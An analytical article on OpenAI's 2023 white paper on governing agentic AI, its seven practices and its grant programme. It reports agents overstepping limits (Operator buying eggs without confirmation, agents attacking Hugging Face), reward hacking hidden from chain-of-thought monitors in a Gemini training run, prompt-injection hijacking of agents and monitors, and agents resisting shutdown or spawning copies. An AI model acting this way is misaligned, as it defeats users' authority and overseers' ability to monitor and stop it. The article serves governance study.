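# OpenAI's 2023 white paper on governing agentic AI systems and its research grants

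## What the white paper means by an agentic system, and who answers for its mistakes

An AI agent is a program that acts towards a goal, for instance by booking a flight or editing a file, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. In December 2023 OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper on how to keep agents safe and who should answer for the harm they cause. The paper defines what makes a system agentic, names the parties who build and use one, and offers seven practices as a starting point for what those parties should expect of each other. Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal and Miles Brundage led the work, with thirteen co-authors. The paper lists Alex Beutel as an author, but OpenAI's web page for it lists Andrea Vallone instead.

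The paper's timing had to do with two products OpenAI had recently released, GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT, and the Assistants API, which let outside programmers connect its models to tools. *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023), the call for grant applications that came with the paper, described both as able to act more autonomously than a model that answers questions. The call offered outside researchers grants of $10,000 to $100,000 to work on the problems the paper had left open.

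The white paper was an attempt to prepare for systems that mostly did not exist yet. The agents available at the time were not impressive. Shavit's favourite example, in the talk *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems* (2024), was an agent told to optimise its own code. It began by starting a second agent with the same instructions, which did the same, and no work ever got done.

### Agenticness

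Shavit and colleagues define "agenticness" as the degree to which a system "can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex ...". The definition has four components.

Goal complexity covers how hard a goal would be for a person and how wide a range of goals the system can reach. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about both programming and law has more of it than a classifier that can only label a text as one or the other. Environmental complexity covers the settings in which a system can succeed, including those with long time spans, several stakeholders and outside tools. A program that plays any board game expertly has more of it than one that only plays chess. Adaptability is how well a system copes with the unexpected. Human customer-service staff have more of it than an automated service that follows fixed rules. Independent execution is how far a system can do without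 human help. A car with level 3 automation, which drives itself under certain conditions, has more of it than a car that someone must steer all the way.

A system can rate high on one component and low on another, and the white paper gives no rule for combining the ratings. We can easily rank the board-game program above the chess program, but ranking either against the car is much harder. The paper also sets no threshold at which a system becomes agentic enough for some duty to apply. It adds that many or all of its practices would hold under other definitions. The lack of a threshold is tolerable in a discussion paper, but a regulator or an insurer would need one.

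"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" also distinguishes agenticness from traits that people often confuse with it. A system can be agentic without consciousness, moral patienthood (the standing of a being whose interests count morally) or motives of its own. Nor does it need a human look or manner, though these may lead people to see it as more agentic, and many programs without a body are more agentic than most robots. The paper generally assumes that people set the goals, which matters for accountability because it means there is always a person or company behind the system's actions.

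Agenticness is also meant to be distinct from how well a system performs a given task and from how general its abilities are. It is distinct from task performance, since a model may do very well on legal questions and still do nothing until someone asks one. It is less clearly distinct from generality, because two of the four components seem to measure generality at least in part. Goal complexity includes the range of goals a system can reach, and the board-game program ranks above the chess program because it plays more games.

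According to a footnote in the white paper, letting a model write out its reasoning before it acts (its "chain of thought") helps it plan, running code helps it work alone, and browsing the web helps it adapt. This bears on who answers for a system's mistakes, because a company that builds a product around someone else's model can add all of these and make the system considerably more agentic without having trained anything.

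### Developer, deployer and user

The model developer trains the model, which broadly determines what the system can do and how it tends to behave. The system deployer builds and runs the product around the model, including its standing instructions (the "system prompt"), tools and interface. The user starts a particular agent and gives it its goal. Shavit and colleagues occasionally mention other parties, such as the compute provider that runs the chips and the third parties an agent deals with.

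The white paper's worked example is a scheduling assistant that an outside company builds on OpenAI's Assistants API. OpenAI is the model developer because it trained GPT-4. It is also a deployer because it runs the model and connects it to tools. The outside company is a deployer too, because it designs the app, chooses the system prompt and supplies the template for email invitations. The customer who wants a meeting is the user. If the outside company had also fine-tuned GPT-4 (trained it further on its own data), it might share the developer's role.

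So even this simple case has two deployers. "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" does not cover how two companies in the same role should divide their duties, which it treats as out of scope. It also does not assign a fixed share of responsibility to each role. For example, if an agent makes medical diagnoses, more responsibility may fall on the user if the user is a hospital doctor, and more on the deployer if a company sells the agent to the public as a personal diagnostic tool.

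### The plane ticket to Japan

In the paper's central example, a user who is not in Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable. The deployer could have blocked any action the user hadn't explicitly approved. The user could have refused to let a system with a reputation for mistakes make purchases, and the airline could have required a human to confirm the sale. Shavit later told the story with a California roll and a $2,000 ticket, leaving out the airline's role.

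A similar but less expensive mistake has since happened with OpenAI's agent Operator. A Washington Post columnist, whose account the NZ Herald reprinted, asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery, and it bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart. This happened on 7 February 2025 and the bill was $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's entry *Operator*. The columnist had asked only for a search, but had logged Operator in to grocery sites that held saved credit cards. OpenAI's stated rule required Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and the company conceded that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards.

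In the plane ticket example, Shavit and colleagues argue, several parties could have prevented the harm, so each can blame the others, and one may even end up responsible for something it could not reasonably have prevented. Accountability is meant to give people a reason to make such harms rarer and milder, as efficiently as possible. For this to work, at least one human or legal entity must be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. That entity can be a corporation but not an AI system alone. Shavit and colleagues conclude that society needs baseline best practices, meaning precautions that prudent developers, deployers and users all know they should take. After an accident, one can then look for the party that didn't follow them.

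In many accidents, several parties could have stepped in, and courts regularly divide blame among those who were careless. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* cites William Landes and Richard Posner's *The Economic Structure of Tort Law*, which belongs to a tradition of assigning liability by considering who could have avoided the loss most cheaply. In the plane ticket example, that is probably the deployer, since a confirmation screen costs less than a more reliable model and requires less effort from users than constant suspicion. The paper does not draw that conclusion.

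The worry about finger-pointing is most persuasive as a point about behaviour before an accident. A court can assign blame afterwards, but Shavit argued that if everybody could have acted, maybe nobody in particular feels responsible, and the fault stays unfixed.

The demand for at least one accountable entity is weaker than it looks. It rules out blaming the machine, but it would be met if everyone agreed that users, who lose out in the cheesecake story, must bear the cost of whatever their agents buy. Developers and deployers would then have little reason to change anything, apart from the fear of a bad reputation. Shavit did expect reputation to have some effect, and imagined something like a Yelp for agents.

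### The Air Canada chatbot

Shavit cited Air Canada as a real example of a company that tried to blame the machine. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied in time, but got no refund.

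The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. He found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. He also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, because customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission" given that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125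 in tribunal fees.

The case supports the white paper on one point, since a company was held responsible for the software, but it is weak evidence for the rest of the argument. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, as the law firm Lerners LLP notes in *It was my chatbot not me*, and Business Law Today cautions that its ruling is not a court decision. The chatbot gave wrong information but took no action. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and no outside developer or supplier was a party who could share the blame. Rivers applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care, without an agreed list of precautions for AI. Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), called the decision an incremental development of the law on pre-programmed tools. If he is right, existing law works fairly well when one business faces one customer, and the difficulty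 the white paper describes arises mainly when several companies are behind the same agent.

California has since passed a statute on the same point. Since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), cites Air Canada as an attempt at this defence and reports no defendant known to have succeeded with it. Under the text of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, defendants can still bring evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, so the statute does not settle how blame is divided among developer, deployer and user.

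### When everyone followed the practices

A baseline of precautions helps identify who is responsible when somebody has skipped one. But an agent can still do damage that nobody foresaw after the developer has tested the model, the deployer has asked for approval before each purchase, and the user has read the request carefully. In that case nobody has fallen short of the baseline, yet *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* calls for someone to be accountable for every direct harm.

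The white paper's demand for an accountable entity points towards strict liability, the rule in accident law that a designated party pays however careful it was. But its method for finding that entity fits a negligence rule, under which parties who took reasonable care pay nothing and the loss stays with the victim. Shavit and colleagues do not choose between the two. They write that they have no strong recommendations yet on how to structure accountability, and mention regulation, insurance contracts and the courts as places where agreed practices might be useful.

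*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* suggests that such accidents are not rare, which makes this gap matter more. It says that developers cannot currently guarantee how a model will behave, that testers will not think of every situation that arises in the real world, and that its recommended practices alone cannot fully mitigate the risks of the systems of 2023.

In the case of the eggs, OpenAI had taken the precaution of requiring confirmation before every purchase, but the precaution failed. Whether OpenAI departed from good practice depends on whether the baseline requires a deployer only to have a safeguard or to have one that works, and if it must work, how reliably.

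Responsibility can also be hard to prove. At a banking conference in November 2026, panelists discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated to software, since a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). Without that record, nobody can tell whether the user was careless or the agent was faulty. In the subtitle of a commentary that month, *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) distinguishes authorisation to spend from authorisation to judge.

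### A baseline from one of the parties

OpenAI both develops and deploys models, so it has a lot to gain from writing a list of precautions that helps decide who pays for an agent's mistakes. When Shavit went through the seven practices, only one, setting an agent's default behaviour, fell first on the model developer, and most fell on the deployer. The white paper also leaves out methods of training models to follow their users' goals, on the ground that these change too quickly for any to count as best practice. That may well be right, and duties on deployers apply to OpenAI's own products too. Still, a company that sells models to other deployers stands to gain if the agreed precautions lie mostly with its customers. It would gain more if compliance also protected against liability. SB 813, a bill before the California Senate in June 2025, would have created a presumption against liability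 for AI models certified by an approved private body.

When one company holds every role, nobody else can be blamed, but it may still be unclear what the company should have done. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. California sued, and in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and alleges that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. An agreed baseline would give a court a firmer standard than the industry's habits for judging that reply.

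Shavit and colleagues respond to the worry about their own position by writing that AI developers "cannot answer these questions alone, nor should they", and that they hope to start a discussion without steering it too strongly. In the talk, Shavit added that OpenAI is often not the deployer and said, "We also just don't know the answers." These candid answers leave open who would settle the baseline, and how. A family physician in the audience asked how users would get a say. Shavit was not leading that work, but suggested that doctors and nurses could go through their existing professional bodies, and expected norms to emerge gradually from cases like Air Canada's. Shavit thought that simply leaving the matter to judges was a poor approach because people needed clear signals of where the norms would fall.

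## The seven practices and the questions each leaves open

The first of the seven practices is to check, before an agent begins work, that it suits the task, and the last is to ensure that it can be stopped. Shavit and colleagues intend the practices as layers, so that if one misses a mistake, another may catch it. They list thirty-five open questions about the practices. Companies have since begun selling agents and published figures about them, so a few of the questions now have partial answers.

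### Evaluating suitability for the task

Before relying on an agent, the deployer or the user should test whether it can do the intended job reliably in the conditions it will face. But even rare errors add up over a long task. If a task has 50 steps and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all 50 succeed is about 61%. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, it is about 95%. For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, the agent can fail only about one step in 5,000. A deployer who tested a single step 300 times would probably see no failures from an agent that reliable, but would probably also see none from an agent that fails one task in twenty.

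Shavit and colleagues suggest testing subtasks separately. One early deployer, building a GPT-4-based troubleshooting agent for Amazon's cloud service, wrote separate tests for gathering information, calculating and reasoning. If there are too many subtasks to cover, deployers could start with the risky ones, such as payments. But an agent can pass every test of this kind and still fail at the job. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was able to send messages and wait for answers, but it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

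The 50-step sum also assumes that errors are never corrected, so an agent that corrects its mistakes will do better than the sum predicts. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found little sign of correction. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Because the study looked only at failed runs, we can't tell how often agents recover.

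It is not yet clear how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the risk is roughly constant for each minute the task would take a human. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long. Ord has since concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that the same pattern would appear if the risk were constant within each task but some tasks were harder than others. Zhao compared repeated runs of the same tasks and found some evidence that the risk rises, under assumptions that the data cannot verify.

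Deployers therefore have no reliable formula for predicting performance on long tasks from results on short ones. Shavit and colleagues had already concluded that there were few better options than testing the whole task in conditions as close as possible to the real ones. A better model doesn't necessarily need less testing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a February 2026 study, reports that consistency often gets worse as models get larger, even though calibration and robustness generally improve.

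This practice depends largely on what counts as "sufficient" evaluation, which remains an open question, and outsiders can seldom see what testing a company has done. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information on 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025 and gave the developers four weeks to correct it. Of 240 entries on safety, eight for each agent, 135 were empty. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a safety report, or "system card", about the agent itself as opposed to the underlying model. A company may test an agent without publishing the results, but then its customers cannot tell whether it was tested.

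### Constraining actions and requiring approval

Some actions, such as a large irreversible payment, are too important to leave to an agent that might get them wrong, so the deployer should make the agent wait for the user's approval. Other actions, such as controlling weapons, may call for an outright ban. Deployers can also make an agent stop after a set period until a human reauthorises it. Shavit and colleagues note that the developer, the deployer or the user could each impose such limits, which would make the agent somewhat less useful.

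Approval only helps if the user understands the request and has time to think about it. A user who gets forty requests an hour will soon approve them all without reading them. This may be worse than having no approval step, because the deployer can point to the recorded approvals and blame the user. Shavit and colleagues mention minimum review times as a possible remedy. Their hardest question here is which actions should need approval, given how reliable the agent has proved to be. If the deployer asks about too few, serious mistakes get through, and if it asks about too many, users stop reading the requests.

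OpenAI has published some evidence on whether its agent asks when it should. *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers an agent that browses the web, runs code and can use a customer's files. OpenAI trained it to seek confirmation before actions that change something in the world, and in tests it did so 91.0% of the time. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because of flaws in the test. Among critical actions, the agent sought confirmation for 100.0% of financial transactions and permission changes, and for 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI published these results five months after Operator bought the eggs without asking. They are encouraging, but OpenAI does not give the number of trials alongside them, and they do not measure whether users read what they approve.

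OpenAI tried to deal with inattention through "watch mode", which pauses an agent working somewhere sensitive, such as a logged-in bank account, if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. Staufer and colleagues found some kind of watch mode in five of the 30 agents they studied. They describe Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, as continuing without approval once the user has started it.

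Bans that depend on training can also fail. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, 89% of the time, whereas OpenAI reports 98% for one version of Operator. A deployer that never connects an agent to a payment system does not have to rely on a refusal. Sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, are another of these stronger limits, but Staufer and colleagues found them documented for only nine agents. The white paper also leaves open how to test a sandbox without running the risk it should contain.

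### Setting default behaviours

Users never state all their preferences, and wouldn't want to, so the model developer should give the model sensible default assumptions. Shavit and colleagues suggest assuming that users prefer an agent not to spend their money, which would have prevented the flight to Japan. Another default is to choose the least disruptive way of reaching the goal. A user could override most of these defaults by asking. Developers and deployers can also build agents that ask for clarification when they are unsure what the user wants.

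These defaults can conflict. An agent that keeps asking questions is irritating and may collect sensitive information it does not need. Even an agent that knows more about its users may not serve them well, since some models tell people what they seem to want to hear. Given the argument about accountability, the most important open question is how to divide responsibility when a deployer uses a model in a way its developer never intended. A default that suits a shopping assistant, such as avoiding expense, could be harmful in an agent that orders urgent hospital supplies. The developer cannot foresee every such product, and the deployer may not know the model's defaults.

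ChatGPT agent's confirmations are a trained default, so the second practice partly depends on the third. OpenAI could set both because it built the model and the product. A company that builds on someone else's model must either rely on the trained default carrying over to its own product or add a check in software.

### Legibility of the agent's activity

Users can catch mistakes more easily if they can see what an agent is doing and why. The deployer should therefore give them a record of its actions, and perhaps its chain of thought and its exchanges with tools and other agents. A record does not slow the agent down as approval does, but users see it only after the agent has acted, so Shavit and colleagues would reserve it for actions that are easier to reverse. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 agents offered detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and six more showed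 only summaries of the reasoning.

A chain of thought may be too long for anyone to read, and it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Shavit and colleagues knew of early research showing that models sometimes do not rely on the reasoning they write out. Asking the agent to justify itself afterwards does not solve the problem, because it is likely to make up a plausible explanation. The central question they leave open is how developers can get faithful accounts of a model's reasoning.

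Google has since reported how a developer can make the problem worse by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run that penalized "reward hacks", shortcuts that earn a good score without properly doing the task. The penalty also put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with it became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of reward hacks stayed roughly constant.

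This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The result also complicates another of the white paper's questions, whether deployers should have to show users an agent's "internal monologue". That requirement might tempt developers to train the monologue to look presentable, which is much the same pressure.

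Shavit and colleagues also ask whether agents should have to reason in natural language. They expected that more compressed reasoning might work better but be unreadable to people. In September 2026, Slashdot relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence (*OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts*). Google DeepMind wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that it was preparing for scenarios in which it could no longer monitor models through their chains of thought.

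### Automatic monitoring

Few users have time to read long records, so a user or deployer can set up a second AI system to check the agent's reasoning and actions against the user's goals. This is much faster and cheaper than human review, but if the monitor is the same model as the agent and reads everything it writes, the computing bill may double, and it rises further if the monitor also writes out its reasoning. Competing deployers therefore have a reason to monitor less. A smaller monitor is cheaper but may miss things. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, is fairly reassuring on this point because it found that GPT-4o could effectively monitor the stronger o3-mini by reading its chain of thought. That saving depends on the reasoning staying informative, which Google's result puts in doubt.

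A monitor may also fail at the same time as the agent. If an attacker plants text that hijacks the agent, the monitor has to read that text too and may also be hijacked, in which case nobody gets a warning. Shavit and colleagues ask how a deployer can verify that a monitor will catch an agent's mistakes when the two were trained similarly or the agent is more intelligent. This seems to me the most serious question in the paper's section on monitoring, because more computing power alone would not resolve it.

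ChatGPT agent's monitoring system works in two stages to keep costs down. A fast classifier checks all traffic for biology-related material, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether the flagged material is dangerous. OpenAI reports that the classifier caught 96.0% of biology-related material in its test. The second model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set. About a third of the items it flagged there were not dangerous, and OpenAI accepted such false alarms in order to catch more of the dangerous content.

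This monitor protects the public from users who might want to make biological weapons, whereas the white paper's monitor protects users from their own agent. It also conflicts with privacy. The system covers every conversation with the agent, staff and biothreat experts may review suspicious ones, and OpenAI may notify the police in extreme cases. This is easy to defend for biological weapons, but Shavit and colleagues worry that people who know they are being watched will censor themselves, and that authoritarian governments could use the same systems for control.

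### Attributability

The likelihood of getting caught may deter criminals from using agents to defraud strangers, even though monitoring will not stop them. Shavit and colleagues raise the possibility of giving each running agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, that links it to its user. They ask whether the authorities that certify websites could serve as a model, but leave open who would issue the identifiers and how others would verify them. Verification would matter because criminals would have a strong incentive to forge the identifiers.

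If every agent had to identify its user everywhere, whoever kept the records could track what people read and buy. The white paper therefore proposes keeping identification optional in many settings, while letting the party dealing with the agent require it when the stakes are high. A bank could refuse to deal with an anonymous agent, for example, while a news site could let it in. This is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't help victims who never deal with the agent, such as the targets of a hacker who used one to prepare an attack.

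In practice, many agents do not reveal that they are agents. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents they studied had published stable technical details that websites could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself. Only ChatGPT agent signed its web requests cryptographically, which lets a site verify where they come from. The signature identifies the product, but the white paper's aim was to identify the person behind it.

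### Interruptibility

The deployer should make sure that a user can stop an agent at any time, either completely or for one kind of action, for instance by withdrawing its access to financial credentials. Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause problems. Suppose an agent is arranging a meeting of five people, and its user shuts it down after it has sent two invitations. Two people now expect a meeting that nobody is organising, and the stopped agent can't write to them. To prepare for this, the agent starts a separate script before it sends the first invitation. If the agent is stopped or crashes, the script tells anyone already invited that the agent has stopped and the meeting may not happen.

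Longer jobs are harder to undo. If the agent had also moved one guest's earlier appointment, the fallback would need to work out whether to move it back, and somebody else might have taken the slot by then. Shavit and colleagues concede that some fallbacks would themselves need an agent. That agent can also make mistakes, and the user may have to stop it too. The main question they leave open is how to design graceful fallbacks for the whole range of things agents do.

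They also want agents not to resist being shut down, and want the user's stop command to reach every agent that the first has started, since an agent may keep launching copies of itself, like the one in Shavit's talk. If the user cannot or will not act, the deployer or the operator of the chips could step in, and might share the responsibility if they failed to. To do so, they would need to know roughly what is running on their machines, which would again reduce privacy somewhat. In an emergency, stopping an agent on which someone's life depends could do more harm than letting it continue.

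Some products don't meet the basic requirement. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four agents had no documented way to do so, even though they run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop all agents at once or withdraw the deployment.

### What the practices leave out

Shavit and colleagues warn that the seven practices are insufficient for mitigating the risks of even 2023's AI systems, "let alone mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced AI". None of the practices covers how to secure agents against hijacking, which Shavit and colleagues correctly expected to be a significant challenge. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent's model without the surrounding filters, it ignored irrelevant or malicious instructions on web pages in 95% to 99.5% of cases. In a harder test, where an attack tried to make it fetch private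 data, it resisted the attack only 67% of the time, compared with 75% for one version of Operator.

The other large omission is how to train a model to follow its user's goals, though the paper does ask which harms, if any, developers can best prevent through training. OpenAI later relied on training models to ask for confirmation and to refuse some tasks, which suggests that training is the best way to prevent quite a few harms. A baseline that leaves out training therefore misses much of what makes an agent safe.

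### Indirect impacts

Even if every party follows every practice, using many agents at once may cause harm that nobody can trace to a single mistake. Shavit and colleagues discuss four such effects. The first is a race to adopt agents. If a software company thinks a rival is using unsupervised coding agents to work faster, it may feel forced to do the same, and both end up with security flaws. The second is that workers may lose their jobs to agents that can adapt to the unexpected, and so can do work that used to be too varied to automate. Agents may also make some workers and small firms more productive, but the gains and losses will probably fall unevenly.

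The third is a shift in the balance between attack and defence. Defenders of computer networks can rely on human monitoring partly because the number of human attackers limits the number of attacks. If agents automate attacks faster than they automate defence, defenders can no longer count on that limit, but if agents help defenders more, security improves. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* does not predict which will happen.

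The fourth is correlated failure, where many agents fail at once or in the same way because they share training data, a model or a power supply. In the white paper's example, a company's loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time and a few employees handle those cases. With 1,000 applications a day, they would handle about ten. If a shared fault takes down every chatbot, they have all 1,000 to handle, a hundred times their normal load, and lending stops. Keeping enough staff for that day would mean paying most of them to do nothing on other days, and a manager would see no evidence in the daily records that such a day will ever come. The 1% figure is reassuring only if failures are independent, which the simple 50-step calculation also assumed. That assumption looks doubtful for the agents now on sale, since Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents they studied depended on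 GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

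## The grants: terms, selection and what is known of the results

OpenAI accepted applications for its agentic AI grants for about five weeks, and by April 2024 it had allocated money to an unknown number of researchers. The terms are still online in the call for applications, but the results are hard to trace because OpenAI says only that the programme has closed on its web page for the white paper, and names no recipients there.

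### Terms and timetable

Each grant was worth between $10,000 and $100,000, depending on the project's scope, and projects were to last between three and eight months. OpenAI might also give API credits (prepaid use of its models by other software), ChatGPT Plus subscriptions or other services if these would help the research. Credits are useful because testing an agent properly means running it many times, and every run costs money.

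Anyone could apply, though OpenAI particularly welcomed academic, non-profit and independent researchers. It would not fund commercial products, but a company that wanted to study a research question seems to have been eligible.

Applications opened on 14 December 2023 and closed at 9 pm Pacific time on 20 January 2024, which gave applicants 37 days, including Christmas and New Year. OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants 20 days later, on 9 February, subject to compliance checks. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) passed the call on to its researchers in a notice, *OpenAI research grants*, which listed the same sums and project lengths.

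The schedule was fast and probably suited people who already had a project in mind. A research group that first had to hire somebody would have struggled to finish within eight months. But agents were changing quickly, and a slower programme might have produced findings about systems that nobody used any more.

### How OpenAI meant to choose

OpenAI's main criterion was whether a proposal could produce "actionable research" on the impacts and risks of agentic systems. It listed four considerations for judging this: relevance to its areas of interest, methodology, the applicants' background and skills, and alignment with OpenAI's mission. The call gives no weights for these and doesn't identify the judges.

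The last criterion is the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's mission is to make sure that everyone benefits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI that works largely on its own and does most paid work better than people. Almost any applicant with a safety project could claim to serve that aim. The criterion may have been a formality, or it may have given OpenAI a reason to turn down work it didn't like, and there is no way to tell which without a record of the decisions.

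OpenAI sought proposals on the seven practices, with one or more questions about each, and on the indirect effects of agents. Some questions were quite practical, such as how designers could give users enough context before they approve an action, and when human oversight is still necessary. OpenAI listed over-reliance on agents, particularly in high-stakes fields, alongside the indirect effects from the white paper, and invited proposals on effects the paper had not discussed.

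OpenAI said it was particularly interested in solutions that could influence the immediate development of agents, "e.g., in the next 12 months". A project that began on the day of notification would have ended between early May and early October 2024. If the twelve months are counted from the call, the longest projects would have ended with about two months left to act on their findings.

This preference favours some of the listed questions over others. In a few months, a researcher could show users several designs for an approval request and count how many mistakes each lets through. Job losses are a much worse fit, because few companies were using capable agents in early 2024, and an eight-month study could do little more than forecast effects that might take years to appear. I suspect that applicants who read the call closely would have chosen to study approval requests.

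Surprisingly, none of the questions in the call is about how to divide responsibility among the developer, the deployer and the user, even though the white paper's central argument is about who should answer for an agent's mistakes. OpenAI did encourage applicants to explore methods that prioritise accountability, and it was open to other questions about governance, so a legal scholar could have proposed a project on liability. But applicants who looked to the list for hints about what would win would have found mainly questions about design, testing and monitoring.

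OpenAI's call does not give a total budget or a planned number of grants. One grant for each of the white paper's thirty-five open questions would have cost between $350,000 and $3.5 million in total. Even the larger amount would have funded only one short project per question. Whole research teams have since worked on several of these questions, such as how to get faithful accounts of a model's reasoning.

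### What OpenAI said about the awards

The best evidence that OpenAI made any awards is a remark by Shavit near the end of the talk on the white paper. In the talk, which OpenAI posted on 26 April 2024, Shavit said that "my colleague Rosie" had spearheaded the programme and that OpenAI had allocated "a whole bunch of large grants" to various people to study the paper's questions. Shavit did not name the recipients or say how many grants there were or how much they totalled. By "large", Shavit presumably meant large for this programme, which capped awards at $100,000.

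In the transcript of the talk, Shavit says "we were excited to see as the results from those grants start coming in", which could mean that some results had already arrived. But the transcript contains errors, including "APREA" for OpenAI's name. It is more likely that Shavit was looking forward to results, because OpenAI posted the talk eleven weeks after the notification date, when even a three-month project that began on that date would still have been running.

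"Rosie" is almost certainly Rosie Campbell. The white paper by Shavit and colleagues lists only one author with that first name. The Roots of Progress Institute's profile page, *Rosie Campbell*, describes Campbell as the leader of OpenAI's Policy Frontiers team, whose subjects included the governance of agentic systems. The identification is an inference, because neither the talk nor the profile connects Campbell's full name with the grants.

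OpenAI has been more open about a later programme than about the agentic AI grants, for which even the number of projects is unclear. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 projects on economic opportunity and resilience.

### What the tax return rules out

OpenAI's nonprofit parent must list on its tax return each American organisation to which it gave more than $5,000 that year. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists 22 grants totalling $7,610,333. None of their stated purposes mentions agents.

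Fourteen of the 22, worth about $4.9 million, are Superalignment research grants, which came from a separate OpenAI programme on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Only four grants of any kind are in the range from $10,000 to $100,000. Three organisations received $100,000 each: Benefits Data Trust for an economic opportunity prize, Digital Green Foundation for work on small-scale farming, and Khan Academy to bring its AI tutor to school districts. Recidiviz received $50,000 as an "OpenAI Foundation Day Grant". None of these four appears to be for research into the white paper's questions.

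The 22 grants listed in the return add up exactly to the nonprofit's total grant spending for the year, and it reported no grants to individuals or foreign organisations. So the nonprofit almost certainly did not pay for the agentic AI programme in 2024, unless it gave one of the grants a misleading label.

This does not contradict Shavit. Most likely one of OpenAI's companies paid, since the nonprofit's return doesn't cover their spending. OpenAI could also have paid some of the money in another year, or given some of the support as credits. If a company did pay, we may know less about the agentic AI grants than about the Superalignment grants only because a different part of OpenAI paid them. The public can see which universities received Superalignment money, and how much, because the nonprofit sent it.

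The nonprofit's return would reveal little about results, because it lists sums and purposes but no findings. OpenAI says the nonprofit may require a grantee to sign a written agreement or report periodically on how it uses the money, depending on the grantee and the type and size of the grant.

### How to tell a funded paper from a similar one

Many papers since 2024 have dealt with the white paper's questions, but their subject alone is weak evidence that the grants funded them, since agents became one of the most popular topics in AI research and many funders supported work on them. Crediting a paper to this programme requires a funding statement or a recipient's account that names the programme.

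"Visibility into AI Agents", by Alan Chan and colleagues, cites the white paper and covers agent identifiers, monitoring and activity records, but the grants cannot have paid for that research. The paper first appeared in January 2024, before OpenAI was due to notify the winners. Its authors could have won a grant for later work.

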